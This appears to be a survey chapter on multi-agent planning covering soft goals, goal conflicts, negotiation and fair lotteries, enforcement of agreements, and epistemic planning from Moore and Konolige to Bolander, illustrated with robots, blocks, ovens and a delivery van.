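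| Stochastic game | Yes | No, everyone sees the state | Yes |

### When one agent has several goals

A single agent can also have more goals than it can achieve, or more than are worth the effort. Planning researchers distinguish hard goals, which every solution must achieve, from soft goals, which a plan may leave unachieved at a stated loss of value. The net benefit of a plan is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions:

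net benefit(π) = Σ v(g) − cost(π), summed over the soft goals g that hold at the end of π

Suppose a rover has a hard goal of ending the day at its base and two soft goals, photographing a rock (worth 8) and photographing a crater (worth 4). Reaching the rock subtracts 5 from the net benefit, and reaching the crater subtracts 6. The net benefit is 12 − 11 = 1 with both photographs and 8 − 5 = 3 with only the rock, so the rover should skip the crater even though it could photograph both.

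A planner that can only minimise costs can solve the same problem if the designer adds, for each soft goal, an action that writes it off at a cost equal to its value. The plan must then achieve or write off every goal. Photographing the rock and writing off the crater costs 5 + 4 = 9, while photographing both costs 11 and writing off both costs 12. The lowest-cost plan is again to photograph only the rock.

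A large enough saving in cost can outweigh a soft goal that has a value, but not one that has strict priority. If the crater photograph had strict priority over everything except getting home, the rover would have to take it whatever the cost, as long as it could still get home. Turrini's agents give their goals this kind of priority. They always prefer an outcome that achieves their goal to one that doesn't, and compare costs only between outcomes that both achieve it or both fail to, so no payment can persuade them to give it up.

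Ordinary numbers can approximate this priority. In one scheme that Turrini describes, an agent that achieves its goal gets a bonus slightly larger than the highest cost it could face. For agent a with its light switch, the highest cost is 5, so a bonus of 6 is enough. An outcome that achieves a's goal is then worth 2 with its switch off and 1 with it on, while the best outcome that doesn't achieve the goal is worth −4.

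The bonus works as long as outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, its size also determines how much extra cost the agent will accept for a better chance of success. With a bonus of 6, agent a would accept an extra cost of 1 only if that raised its chance of reaching its goal by more than 1/6. Under a strict priority, it would accept any cost for any improvement in that chance. Ordinary expected utility cannot represent these preferences, and Turrini notes that games between agents with such preferences may lack an equilibrium.

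De Weerdt and Clement describe the typical problem of an individual agent as a set of goals with rewards and actions with costs. They define a solution for the group as a plan that results in "a set of achieved goals for some of the agents". Because the definition requires achieved goals for only "some" agents, a plan can be a solution even if it achieves none of a particular agent's goals.

### One van and two robots

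A van can make one trip. Robot R1 wants a delivery in the north, which it values at 6, and robot R2 wants one in the south, which it values at 4. The trip costs 3 in either direction, and the robot that gets the delivery pays. Three of the approaches above give three different results:

| Approach | Serve R1 | Serve R2 | Stay parked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of both goals | Fails | Fails | Fails | No solution |
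| Soft goals, added up | 3 | 1 | 0 | Serve R1 |
| Separate goals (R1's payoff, R2's payoff) | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Serve R1 or R2 |

The conjunction fails because no single trip goes both north and south. The failure shows that something is wrong but not that two agents' goals clash, because the planner would return the same failure if R1 were the only customer and the northern road were blocked.

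If the planner adds up the soft goals, the van serves R1, for a net benefit of 6 − 3 = 3, compared with 4 − 3 = 1 for serving R2. De Weerdt and Clement call the sum of all the agents' benefits social welfare. But the planner would receive the same numbers if one firm owned both parcels and valued the northern delivery at 6 and the southern one at 4. For that firm, leaving the southern parcel behind is a sensible trade-off between its own goals, whereas with two owners the same plan decides a dispute in favour of R1's owner. The planner reports an optimal plan in both cases, so its output doesn't show whether there was a conflict. If the same choice comes up on ten days, R1 gains 30 and R2 gains nothing, and each day's plan is still optimal.

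The sum also requires the two robots' values to be in the same units. Suppose that R2's owner counts in a currency worth a tenth as much, and the designer forgets to convert it. R2's value becomes 40, its cost 30 and its net benefit 10, so the van goes south. Neither robot's wishes have changed. (R2 could get the same result by exaggerating.)

With separate goals, the planner can rule out leaving the van parked, because serving R1 is better for R1 and no worse for R2, but it cannot choose between the two trips. Ziparo's doctoral thesis, *Robot Teams for Multi-Objective Tasks* (2008), gives a similar case with three possible solutions worth ⟨1, 3⟩, ⟨3, 1⟩ and ⟨1, 1⟩ on two objectives. The last is clearly the worst. The other two are Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Ziparo argues that if someone can write a single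 function that weighs the objectives against each other, the problem had only one objective to begin with.

Ziparo counts agents as a team if each is willing to advance the others' objectives unless that harms its own. R1 and R2 could both meet this definition and still disagree about the van, since whichever gives way loses its own delivery. Settling the disagreement requires an added rule, such as taking turns, tossing a coin or choosing the highest total. Making the worse-off robot as well off as possible would not settle it, because one robot gets 0 whatever the van does.

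If the robots can pay each other, there is a good argument for choosing the highest total. R1 could take the trip and give R2 a payment of 2. R1 would keep 1, and R2 would have 2 instead of the 1 it would get from its own delivery. *Transferable Utility Planning Games*, by Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, connects planning to the branch of game theory that allows such transfers, and values each group of agents by the joint plans it can carry out. But to work out who should pay whom, the planner needs to know which robot gets which benefit, and a model that has only the total doesn't include that information.

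### When a group counts as one agent

People often describe a group as though it had a single goal, such as when they talk about what a country wants. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for when this is justified. They treat a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by assuming that it acts rationally towards a goal. Its members don't need a leader, or even the same objectives.

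The test compares a detailed causal model, which includes every member's decisions, with a simple one that replaces the group with a single agent. The two must agree about what normally happens, and must still agree after someone changes part of the detailed model, such as a member's preferences, and makes the corresponding change to the simple one. Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude trivial cases. Anything counts as rational if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally, so they look for agents whose behaviour changes with their circumstances.

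Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common machine learning design in which a program learns by trial and error. One part, the critic, tries to predict the reward that each action will bring, and the other, the actor, chooses actions to get the highest prediction. Neither part has the goal of maximising the reward itself. For a version with a single decision, however, they prove that the two parts together behave as one agent that maximises the real reward, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

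They also simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's country, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The simple model gives each country a utility function of the same form. The researchers then change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and compare how well the simple model and a baseline that ignores the changes predict each country's new level of pollution.

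| Voting method | Error of the simple model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The simple model works well for the first two methods but does worse than the baseline for the third. Whether a country behaves like one agent therefore depends on how it combines its citizens' preferences. The experiment is a deliberately simple illustration, and it somewhat favours the first method, because the simple model relies on an assumption known to hold for that method but only guessed for the others. Much of the error for the third method probably comes from the random choice of citizen, which no model of this kind could predict.

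The same test applies to the van. If a dispatcher always chooses the trip with the highest total net benefit, the dispatcher and robots together look from outside like one agent that values the northern delivery at 6 and the southern one at 4. If R2's value rises to 8, such an agent would send the van south, and so does the dispatcher. This dispatcher therefore passes the test, even though R2 never gets a delivery while its value stays at 4. A dispatcher that alternates between the robots regardless of their values fails, because it doesn't send the van south on R1's days.

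## When goals conflict, and what agents can agree on

A dispatcher with a fixed rule can always choose between R1's delivery and R2's. Without a dispatcher, the two robots have to agree between themselves, and what they can agree on depends on how they conflict. Some conflicts disappear if one robot waits briefly, but others remain whatever the robots do.

### Four kinds of conflict

Any goal corresponds to a set of states, namely those in which the agent has what it wants. Let G₁ be this set for agent 1 and G₂ for agent 2, and let R be the set of states that the agents can bring about with some joint plan. The agents have a goal conflict if no state belongs to all three sets:

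R ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ = ∅

This can happen because no state satisfies both goals, or because such states exist but the agents have no way of reaching them.

Plan interference, by contrast, is a clash between particular plans, and a different joint plan would avoid it. "Conflict" can also mean competition over a resource or a dispute about who should do the work.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Does some joint plan achieve both goals? |
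|---|---|---|
| Plan interference | Two robots' shortest routes bring them to the same crossing at the same moment | Yes, one of them can wait |
| Competition for a resource | Two robots each need a full battery, and there is one charging station | Yes, if the station has enough power for both |
| Contradictory goals | One robot wants the white block on the black one, and the other wants the black block on the white one | No |
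| Dispute over costs | Two robots both want a heavy gate open, and each wants the other to push it | Yes, but they disagree about which plan to use |

Competition for a resource overlaps with the other kinds. If the charging station has plenty of power, the robots only have to take turns, so the problem is plan interference. If it has enough to charge only one battery, they have a goal conflict.

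Agents who can keep their plans from interfering may still disagree about who should bear the burden. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, describe a husband and wife who share a car. The best plan for each is to drive to work, but they can't both do that separately. The husband can drop his wife off and then drive on to his own job, but that makes his journey longer than if he drove alone, and he might prefer that she took a taxi.

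### Two robots in one cell

Some planning systems count only interference as conflict. *Tensor-Coord* (Rastogi, 2026) presents one for robots that deliver packages on a small grid. A language model, GPT-5, writes a separate plan for each robot. In one example, robot 0 has to cross the grid from (0,0) to (4,4) and robot 1 from (4,0) to (0,4), so their paths meet at (2,2). The system counts a conflict whenever two robots break a coordination rule at the same time step, and the delivery task's only rule is that two robots must not occupy the same cell.

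The program stores the joint plan as an array of numbers, indexed by robot, time step and action, and approximates the array with a sum of simpler patterns. Where the approximation is poor for two robots at the same time step, the program flags a likely conflict. It then adds an instruction to the robots' next prompts, such as "avoid this cell at this step", and the language model tries again. This repeats for up to five rounds.

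Rastogi ran each setting five times. The program removed every conflict in all five runs with two robots, in four with three robots, in three with four robots, and in only one with five robots on a slightly larger grid. (The array records the robots' moves but not their positions. By itself, it therefore can't distinguish a collision from two robots making the same moves in different corners.)

Suppose there is only one package, which robot 0 must deliver to the north-east corner and robot 1 to the south-west corner. This case is not in the paper, but its definitions cover it. Under them, a joint plan is conflict-free when the robots never share a cell and each robot's plan would reach its goal if that robot acted alone. Both plans would succeed alone, and keeping the robots in separate cells is easy, so the joint plan counts as conflict-free even though whichever robot arrives second will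 find no package. Changing routes cannot help, because the package cannot end up in both corners.

A count of zero collisions does not show that robots reached their goals, even when those goals are compatible, because robots that all waited forever would avoid collisions but deliver nothing. When a prompt contained more than 15 constraints, the language model sometimes returned nothing, and the robot waited where it was. Rastogi notes that this sometimes removed a conflict by accident.

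### Cooperative, compromise and conflict encounters

Zlotkin and Rosenschein instead ask what each agent would gain from an agreement. Their model, a state-oriented domain, consists of the possible states of the world, the agents, the available joint plans, and the cost of each agent's role in each plan. An encounter adds a starting state and, for each agent, a set of goal states.

Actions in these domains can have side effects that hurt or help another agent. On a weekday, taking the shared car leaves the other person without one. At the weekend, if the wife drives to a baseball game, she also makes room in the garage, where her husband wants to do carpentry.

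The worth of a goal is the highest cost that the agent would accept to achieve it. A deal gives an agent a utility equal to this worth minus the expected cost of its role, and the agent accepts the deal only if the result is not negative. Zlotkin and Rosenschein then sort encounters by comparing the available deals with what each agent could do if it were alone in the world:

- In a cooperative encounter, some deal achieves both goals and leaves both agents better off than if they were alone.
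- In a compromise encounter, both agents would rather be alone, but there are deals that achieve both goals at a cost they will accept.
- In a conflict encounter, no deal that achieves both goals is acceptable to both agents.

An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. The term "conflict encounter" is broader than "goal conflict" because it includes cases in which a joint plan would achieve both goals but require more effort than the agents will accept.

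Their examples use three slots on a table. A white block is in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. Picking up or putting down a block costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time. In the compromise example, two grey blocks are also stacked in slot 3.

| Encounter | Agent 1's goal | Agent 2's goal | Cost for each agent alone | Cost of the joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 | 2 for each agent |
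| Compromise | White in slot 2, on top of some block | Black in slot 1, on top of some block | 2 | 6 for one agent and 2 for the other |
| Conflict | White on black in slot 2 | Black on white in slot 1 | 2 | No such plan |

In the cooperative encounter, an agent working alone would have to move one block out of the way before placing the other. Together, the agents pick up both blocks at once and swap them.

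In the compromise encounter, each agent alone would simply put its own block on top of the other's. To achieve both goals, they need the grey blocks as bases. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Agent 1 picks up the white block and holds it.
2. Agent 2 moves one grey block to slot 1.
3. Agent 2 moves the black block onto that grey block.
4. Agent 2 moves the other grey block to slot 2.
5. Agent 1 puts the white block on it.

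Agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 pays 6. The agents can also swap roles, and they need a way to decide who gets the expensive one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose a lottery in which the agents agree on the probability that each takes each role. Suppose that agent 1's goal is worth 3 to it and agent 2's goal is worth 6. The two worths add up to 9 and the plan costs 8, so there is 1 unit of utility to share. To share it equally, the agents give agent 1 the cheap role with probability 7/8:

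- Agent 1's expected utility is 3 − (7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6) = 1/2.
- Agent 2's expected utility is 6 − (1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6) = 1/2.

This split also maximises the product of the two utilities, which is John Nash's criterion for a fair bargain. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the same criterion in their negotiation rules. Agent 2 does most of the work only because it cares more about its goal, so each agent has a reason to understate how much it values its goal.

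A lottery of this kind works if the agents' worths add up to at least the plan's total cost and the smaller worth is at least the lower of the two roles' costs. If the worths were 1 and 10, for example, their total would be high enough, but the first agent would refuse even if it were certain to get the lower-cost role.

Some agents will do any amount of work to achieve their goals, so a fair share of the work can't be calculated from what those goals are worth to them. For these agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest a rule of tidiness. A tidy agent offers to do enough of the joint plan to leave the other agent less work than it would need to achieve its goal alone. Two tidy agents can always reach an agreement if some joint plan achieves both their goals.

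### Tossing a coin for the goal

When the goals contradict each other, the agents can still agree on a fair way to choose between them. The simplest is to toss a coin and let the winner pursue its goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that maximising the product of utilities always leads to a fair coin, however much more one agent has at stake. If agent 1 wins with probability p, the product is

p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂)

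where w is the worth of each agent's goal and c the cost of achieving it alone. The worths and costs only multiply the result, so the best p is always 1/2. An agent whose goal already holds at the start will refuse to toss at all, since it can keep what it has by letting the negotiation fail.

Agents with contradictory goals may also have work in common. In one example, both agents want to reverse a stack of two blocks, but they disagree about where a third block should go. Each agent's whole goal is worth 12 to it and would cost 10 to achieve alone. If they toss the coin immediately and the winner does everything, each has an expected utility of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss the coin, the winner needs only 2 more to move the third block. Each agent's expected utility is then ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein print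 4 for this case, but their own formula gives 3, because the loser pays for its share of the first stage too.)

If each goal were worth only 8, neither agent would find it worthwhile to work alone. Reversing the stack together and then tossing the coin would still give each an expected utility of 1. Both agents can therefore expect to gain from working together, even though one will not achieve its goal.

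They can also agree that the loser will help the winner. Suppose there are two stacks. Agent 1 wants only the first reversed, and agent 2 wants only the second reversed. Each goal is worth 10, and reversing a stack costs 8 for one agent working alone or 2 each for two agents working together. If the winner works alone, each agent's expected utility is ½ × (10 − 8) = 1. If both work on the winner's stack, it is ½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (−2) = 3. That is more than the 2 each agent would get if the other did not exist, even though they have no subgoal in common.

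An agreement to gamble can even have a higher expected utility than a plan that achieves both goals. In a larger example, each agent's goal is worth 26. A joint plan for both goals takes an average of 24 units of work per agent, leaving each a utility of 2. The agents could instead do only the shared part of the work, 4 units each, and toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. The winner would do 10 more units and have a utility of 26 − 14 = 12, and the loser would have −4, for an average of 4. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents care only about expected utility, but a customer who needs a delivery to arrive would presumably choose the joint plan despite its lower average.

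The fair coin is often inefficient. For the van with one trip, it gives R1 and R2 average net benefits of 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2. Always serving R1 gives a total of 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave payments between agents out of their model, but they note that payments could make the result both fair and efficient.

When many agents compete for a resource that can be divided, they can use prices instead of bargaining in pairs. In *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, Wellman calls this approach market-oriented programming. It solves such problems by computing the equilibrium of an artificial economy. In the basic procedure, each agent reports how much of each good it would buy or sell at current prices. An auctioneer raises the price of any good for which demand exceeds supply, lowers the price where supply exceeds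 demand, and asks again. If 100 minutes of radio time are available and the agents want 140 at a price of 1, the price rises until they want only 100. When every market balances, no agent can do better without another doing worse. The agents don't need to know one another's goals, but the method assumes that they ignore their own influence on prices, which is realistic only if each is a small part of the market. Prices may never settle if agents need goods together, such as trucks and fuel, because a higher price for one then reduces demand for the other. The usual guarantees also require quantities that can vary smoothly, which rules out a van that either makes its one trip or doesn't. An agent that starts with little to trade may get very little.

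### Offer groups and the prisoner's dilemma

Rosenschein and Genesereth, who named the benevolent agent assumption in 1985, proposed a way for agents to make deals without it. Each agent chooses a fallback move and, at the same time, submits an offer group, a list of joint outcomes it would accept. If one outcome is on every list, it becomes the deal. If several are, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out their parts of the deal. If no outcome is on every list, each agent makes its fallback move.

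They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory with the following payoffs:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without deals, defecting is the best response to either choice, so both agents defect and get 1. With offer groups, agent 1 can reason as follows:

1. It can safely offer the outcome in which it gets 5. If agent 2 doesn't accept, agent 1 has lost nothing.
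2. It need not offer the outcome in which it gets 0, because it can get at least 1 by defecting without a deal.
3. It need not offer mutual defection, because both agents prefer mutual cooperation.
4. Agent 2 can reason in the same way, so it won't offer the outcome in which it gets 0, which is the one that gives agent 1 its 5. Since agent 1 cannot get its favourite deal, it loses nothing by adding mutual cooperation to its list, and may gain.

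Each agent therefore offers its own favourite outcome and mutual cooperation. Their favourites differ, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome both offer, and each gets 3. The proof assumes that each agent takes the other's offers to be rational and fixed in advance, and knows that the other reasons this way.

The argument shows that offering mutual cooperation is rational, but not that leaving it out is irrational. If agent 2 lists only its own favourite, agent 1 gets 1 whatever it offers, unless it accepts 0. Two agents that both hold out for 5 are therefore also in equilibrium. Holding out gains nothing in this game, which is a good reason not to do it. But in the game of chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to settle for less has a reason to list only its favourite. Rosenschein and Genesereth acknowledge that if both agents think like this, they will fail to agree.

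### Taking the benefit and leaving

Rosenschein and Genesereth write that there is no dilemma once the agents can communicate, but their mechanism also compels the agents to carry out the deal. If the arbiter announces mutual cooperation and then lets the agents do as they like, they face the original table again. Agent 1 gets 5 by breaking the deal if agent 2 keeps it, and 1 rather than 0 if agent 2 breaks it too. Both agents therefore defect, as they would have without the announcement.

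With these payoffs, a fine for breaking the deal must be more than 2 to outweigh the gain from cheating an honest partner. If the authority catches only half of those who cheat, the fine must be more than 4.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume binding commitments. Designers build agents that keep their public promises, and somebody can monitor this and enforce it if necessary. Without that assumption, the agreement to help the winner reverse its stack fails after the coin toss. The loser leaves because helping would cost it 2 for no benefit. The winner then does the work alone at a cost of 8, and the expected utility of the agreement falls from 3 to 1.

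In the compromise encounter, an agent can gain by leaving before finishing its role. Agent 2's goal is to have the black block on top of another block in slot 1, which is achieved after step 3. If it leaves then, instead of moving the second grey block, it has spent 4 on a goal worth 6 and gains 2, whereas finishing its role would have left it with 0. Agent 1 is still holding the white block, and slot 2 is empty. To achieve its own goal, agent 1 would have to put the white block down, fetch the grey one and then move the white one onto it, which takes five more operations. The goal is worth only 3, so agent 1 gives up and loses the 1 it has already spent.

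Changing the order of the work doesn't solve this. If agent 1 starts by picking up the black block, agent 2 can move the white block into place before it finishes preparing the base for the black one. Agent 1 has then achieved its goal while still holding the block that agent 2 needs. It can leave without putting the block down, which saves it the cost of that action, and agent 2 will have incurred a cost of 6 without achieving its goal.

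The cooperative encounter does not have this problem. Each agent can pick up the block it cares about, and it achieves its goal with its own last action, putting that block down, so neither gains by leaving early. Some agreements therefore hold without enforcement, but overall benefit to both agents is not enough to make an agreement hold.

One remedy is to change the payoffs with a contract. Suppose that both agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperating partner must pay that partner 3. The defector then gets 2 instead of 5, and the partner gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is now each agent's best choice whatever the other does, provided that someone enforces the contract.

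Recent experiments with language models fit this analysis. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect when they play a social dilemma only once. It compares four remedies: repeated play, reputations, a third party that decides for the players, and contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and third-party mediators worked best. Repeated play worked much less well when players kept changing partners. These are small games with stated payoffs, so they test whether models respond to enforceable terms, not whether anyone could enforce such terms in practice.

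An outside authority can enforce a deal only if it knows what the agents agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats contracts as a solution because they give the agents and the authority a common record. The paper tests language-model agents that negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal notation to ordinary language, and finds that the agents bargain poorly when their positions are unequal. Wording matters in cases like the blocks example, where a contract that required agent 2 only to put the black block on a grey one would let it leave after step 3. To protect agent 1, the contract must also require agent 2 to move the second grey block, which does nothing for agent 2's own goal.

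## What an agent must know about others in order to act

A contract can require agent 2 to move a grey block, but agent 2 can do so only if it knows which block the contract means. Early planners mostly ignored this difficulty, because they assumed complete knowledge of the situation. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, dropped that assumption and formalised two links between knowledge and action: an agent may need knowledge in order to act, and it may gain knowledge by acting. (Five years later, Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, still described most planning research as assuming complete knowledge.)

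### Knowing which action to take

Moore's main example is a locked safe. Dialling the combination will open the safe, and almost anybody can physically dial it. But an agent that doesn't know the combination cannot open the safe by following the instruction "dial the combination".

In STRIPS, a designer could give the action of opening a safe the precondition that the agent knows the combination. Making a phone call would need a separate precondition about knowing the number, and pushing a block somewhere would need one about knowing where that place is. Moore replaced all of these with one rule, that an agent can achieve a goal with an action only if it knows which action that is. Someone who knows how to dial combinations in general knows which action to take once they know which safe and which combination. The phrase "the combination of the safe" describes the right numbers but doesn't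 identify them, so the agent needs the numbers themselves, such as "11L-22R-33L".

An agent need not know every action in a plan before it starts. If the combination is on a piece of paper, the agent can plan to read the paper and then dial, although it cannot yet say what it will dial. By Moore's definition, a two-step plan is within an agent's power if taking the first step puts it in a position to achieve the goal with the second. If the plan branches, the agent must know which branch applies by the time it gets there. (Moore treats skills such as playing the piano as physical preconditions, since no collection of facts turns somebody into a pianist.)

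The second link is easiest to see in a test, such as dipping litmus paper into a solution to find out whether it is acidic. The agent can learn this from the paper's colour only if it knows that somebody dipped the paper and how the colour depends on acidity. Someone who finds the red paper later, without knowing that it was dipped, learns only that it is red.

Moore represents this reasoning with possible worlds. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Before the test, some of these worlds have an acid solution and others an alkaline one. Dipping the paper turns it red in the acid worlds and blue in the alkaline ones. When the agent sees red, it discards the worlds with blue paper, and the solution is acid in all the worlds that remain. If the worlds differed in who mixed the solution before the test, the remaining ones still do, so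 the agent has not learned who mixed it.

### Beliefs as sentences that an agent can prove

Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, accepted Moore's account of how knowledge and action interact but represented beliefs differently. Each agent has a theory, which consists of some basic facts and rules and everything that follows from them. If agent A0 starts with "block B is on block C" and the rule that a block with something on top is not clear, then A0 also believes that C is not clear. Konolige then defines belief and knowledge as follows:

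- An agent believes a sentence if the sentence is provable in its theory.
- An agent knows a sentence if it believes it and the sentence is true.

The planner describes these theories in a metalanguage, a separate language that has names for the agents' sentences, so it can record incomplete information about another agent. If A1 has looked at an oven and A0 has not, A0 can record that either A1 believes the oven is lit or A1 believes it is unlit, which makes A1 worth asking. The sentence "A1 believes that the oven is either lit or unlit" is true of every agent, so it doesn't help A0 choose whom to ask.

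When the metalanguage represents the planning agent's own view, "true" means believed by that agent. If A0 is wrong about the oven and A1 is right, A0 will count A1's belief as a mistake.

Konolige found possible worlds unintuitive, and he objected that they make every agent know all the consequences of what it knows, even though real agents have limited time to reason. The metalanguage could describe a weaker reasoner by specifying which inferences it makes. But Konolige leaves that problem aside and gives every agent full logical deduction, so his agents also know all the consequences of what they know.

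### The pilot-light test

Konolige's main example is a gas oven with a pilot light that nobody can see. If the pilot light is on, turning on the oven lights it. If the pilot light is off, the oven stays as it was, lit or unlit. Turning on the oven changes nothing else, and an agent standing at an oven can always see whether it is lit. A0 knows these rules. It also knows that it is at the oven and that the oven is unlit. It can find out about the pilot light as follows:

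1. A0 turns on the oven, and knows that it has done so.
2. A0 is still at the oven, so it can see whether the oven is lit.
3. If the oven is unlit, A0 reasons that a working pilot light would have lit it. The pilot light was therefore off.
4. If the oven is lit, A0 remembers that it was unlit before. With the pilot light off, the oven would have stayed unlit. The pilot light was therefore on.
5. Turning on the oven does not affect the pilot light, so it is still in the same state.

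A0 can consider both cases before it touches the oven, so it can include the test in a plan. It knows that it will learn the answer from the test, even though it can't yet tell what the answer will be.

Step 4 depends on A0's memory. If the oven had already been lit, it would have stayed lit with the pilot light on or off, and A0 would have learned nothing. If A1 arrives after the test and sees an unlit oven, it cannot conclude that the pilot light is off, because it doesn't know that anybody tried to light the oven. A0 and A1 see the same oven but have different beliefs about it. To predict what A1 will conclude, a planner must track which events A1 has witnessed.

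In Konolige's system, beliefs about past situations are permanent, which causes trouble if one of them was false. Suppose A0 believes the oven is unlit and then discovers that it was lit all along. Its theory now contains a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. Konolige recognised this problem, known as belief revision, but did not try to solve it.

### Predicting what each agent will know

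Konolige requires a plan to be executable, meaning the agent must know which action each step refers to when the time comes to take it. A robot told to light John's oven cannot carry out the instruction unless it knows which oven is John's.

This requirement means that a planner must predict what an agent will believe. Suppose somebody asks A0 the time. A0 plans to look at its watch and then say the time. While planning, it doesn't know the time, but it can work out that it will after looking at the watch. A planner that considered only A0's present beliefs would reject the plan.

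When a plan relies on another agent to carry out a step, the planner must consider what that agent will believe at that point. If A0 wants A1 to light John's oven, A0 does not need to know which oven is John's, as long as it can predict that A1 will know. Otherwise the plan needs an earlier step in which somebody tells A1. In the two-robot planner that Konolige had designed with Nilsson, A1 likewise had to be able to work out how to achieve the goal it was given.

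Konolige points out that this requires no new kind of representation, since a planner that predicts its own beliefs can represent another agent's in the same way. But it requires much more deduction at every step of the search. He suggests proving general results in advance, such as that turning on an unlit oven reveals the state of its pilot light. He also suggests finding a plan that would work physically and only then checking whether the agents would know enough to carry it out. But a plan can work physically without steps such as asking a question, so the search may leave them out, and the planner may have to reject many plans before it finds an executable one.

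### McCarthy's objections and common knowledge

Konolige also applies his method to a puzzle about three wise men. A king paints a white spot on each man's forehead and tells them all that at least one spot is white. Each man can see the others' spots but not his own. The king asks each in turn what colour his spot is. The first two say they don't know, and the third correctly says his is white.

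The third man can reason that if the first man had seen two black spots, the first man would have known that his own was white, so at least one of the other two spots must be white. The second man can work this out as well, so if he had seen a black spot on the third man, he would have known that his own was white. He didn't know, so the third man's spot must be white.

The third man therefore has to work out what the second concluded about what the first could see. He also relies on everybody having heard the king and knowing that the others heard him. Konolige handles this with "common facts". A common fact is true, every agent knows it, and every agent knows that it is a common fact.

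McCarthy (1981), in *Comments on "A First Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action"*, called this an "adhocery". He asked what would happen if a fourth person arrived later. The three men would share knowledge that the newcomer lacked, but every agent knows Konolige's common facts, so they cannot represent this knowledge.

The usual solution is to say which group has the common knowledge. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, gives the standard definition. For a group α and a statement φ, E_α φ means that everyone in α knows or believes φ. The group has common knowledge or common belief of φ if this holds at every level:

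E_α φ, E_α E_α φ, E_α E_α E_α φ, and so on without end

The higher levels can matter in practice. Suppose two robots must lift a beam at the same moment because it will break if either lifts alone. Robot 1 sends the message "lift at noon" over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. Robot 2 receives it, but robot 1 doesn't know that. If robot 2 sends a confirmation, it doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Every successful message adds a level of knowledge, but the sender of the last message is always unsure whether it got through. An announcement that both robots hear while they can see each other listening creates all the levels at once.

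McCarthy also objected that Konolige assumes the first two men's ignorance when it should follow from the facts of the puzzle. This matters for planning because A0 has to predict what A1 will not know in order to decide whether A1 needs to be told which oven is John's. McCarthy wrote that his 1978 treatment could derive the men's ignorance using possible worlds, which is a point in favour of that approach, though Konolige had rejected it.

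A further criticism was that what counts as knowing who somebody is depends on the question. "That guy there" may be a good answer to "Who is Bill?", and "Bill" may be a good answer to "Who is that guy there?" Konolige's system gives each object a fixed standard name, and an agent knows which object a description refers to if it can connect the description to that name. McCarthy accepted that this approach would solve many problems but wanted its limits stated. For example, a robot that knows the serial number of John's oven may still be unable to find it in the kitchen.

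### Planning for what others will know

In epistemic planning, goals and actions can involve what agents know or believe. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) explains the approach with the example of a father whose daughter's birthday present is at one of two post offices, but he doesn't know which. He wants to bring it home and wrap it without his daughter finding out that he has it. The last part of the goal is about her knowledge, so an ordinary STRIPS goal cannot express it.

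The planner represents the situation as a set of possible worlds, with links between worlds that a given agent cannot tell apart. An action is a set of possible events. Each event has preconditions and effects, and there are links between events that an agent cannot tell apart. To work out the result of an action, the planner pairs each world with each event that could happen in it. For agent i, the rule for linking the resulting pairs is:

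(w, e) ~ᵢ (w′, e′) if and only if w ~ᵢ w′ and e ~ᵢ e′

In other words, the agent can distinguish two outcomes if it could already distinguish the worlds or if it can distinguish the events. The table follows the father's two worlds through the start of his plan:

| Step | World 1 | World 2 | Can he tell which world he is in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | He is at home, and the present is at office 1 | He is at home, and the present is at office 2 | No |
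| Go to office 1 | He is at office 1, and so is the present | He is at office 1, and the present is at office 2 | No |
| Try to collect the present | He has the present | He is at office 1 without the present | Yes |

Trying to collect the present succeeds in world 1 and fails in world 2, and the father will notice which happens. He must allow for both worlds while planning, but he can plan to go home and wrap the present if he has it (four actions in total) or continue to office 2 if he does not (six in total).

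A daughter's knowledge affects where her father should wrap her present. In Bolander's model, an agent in another place cannot distinguish the wrapping from nothing happening. If the daughter is at home, the father should therefore wrap the present at the post office. A planner that considered only physical facts would treat home and the post office as equally good.

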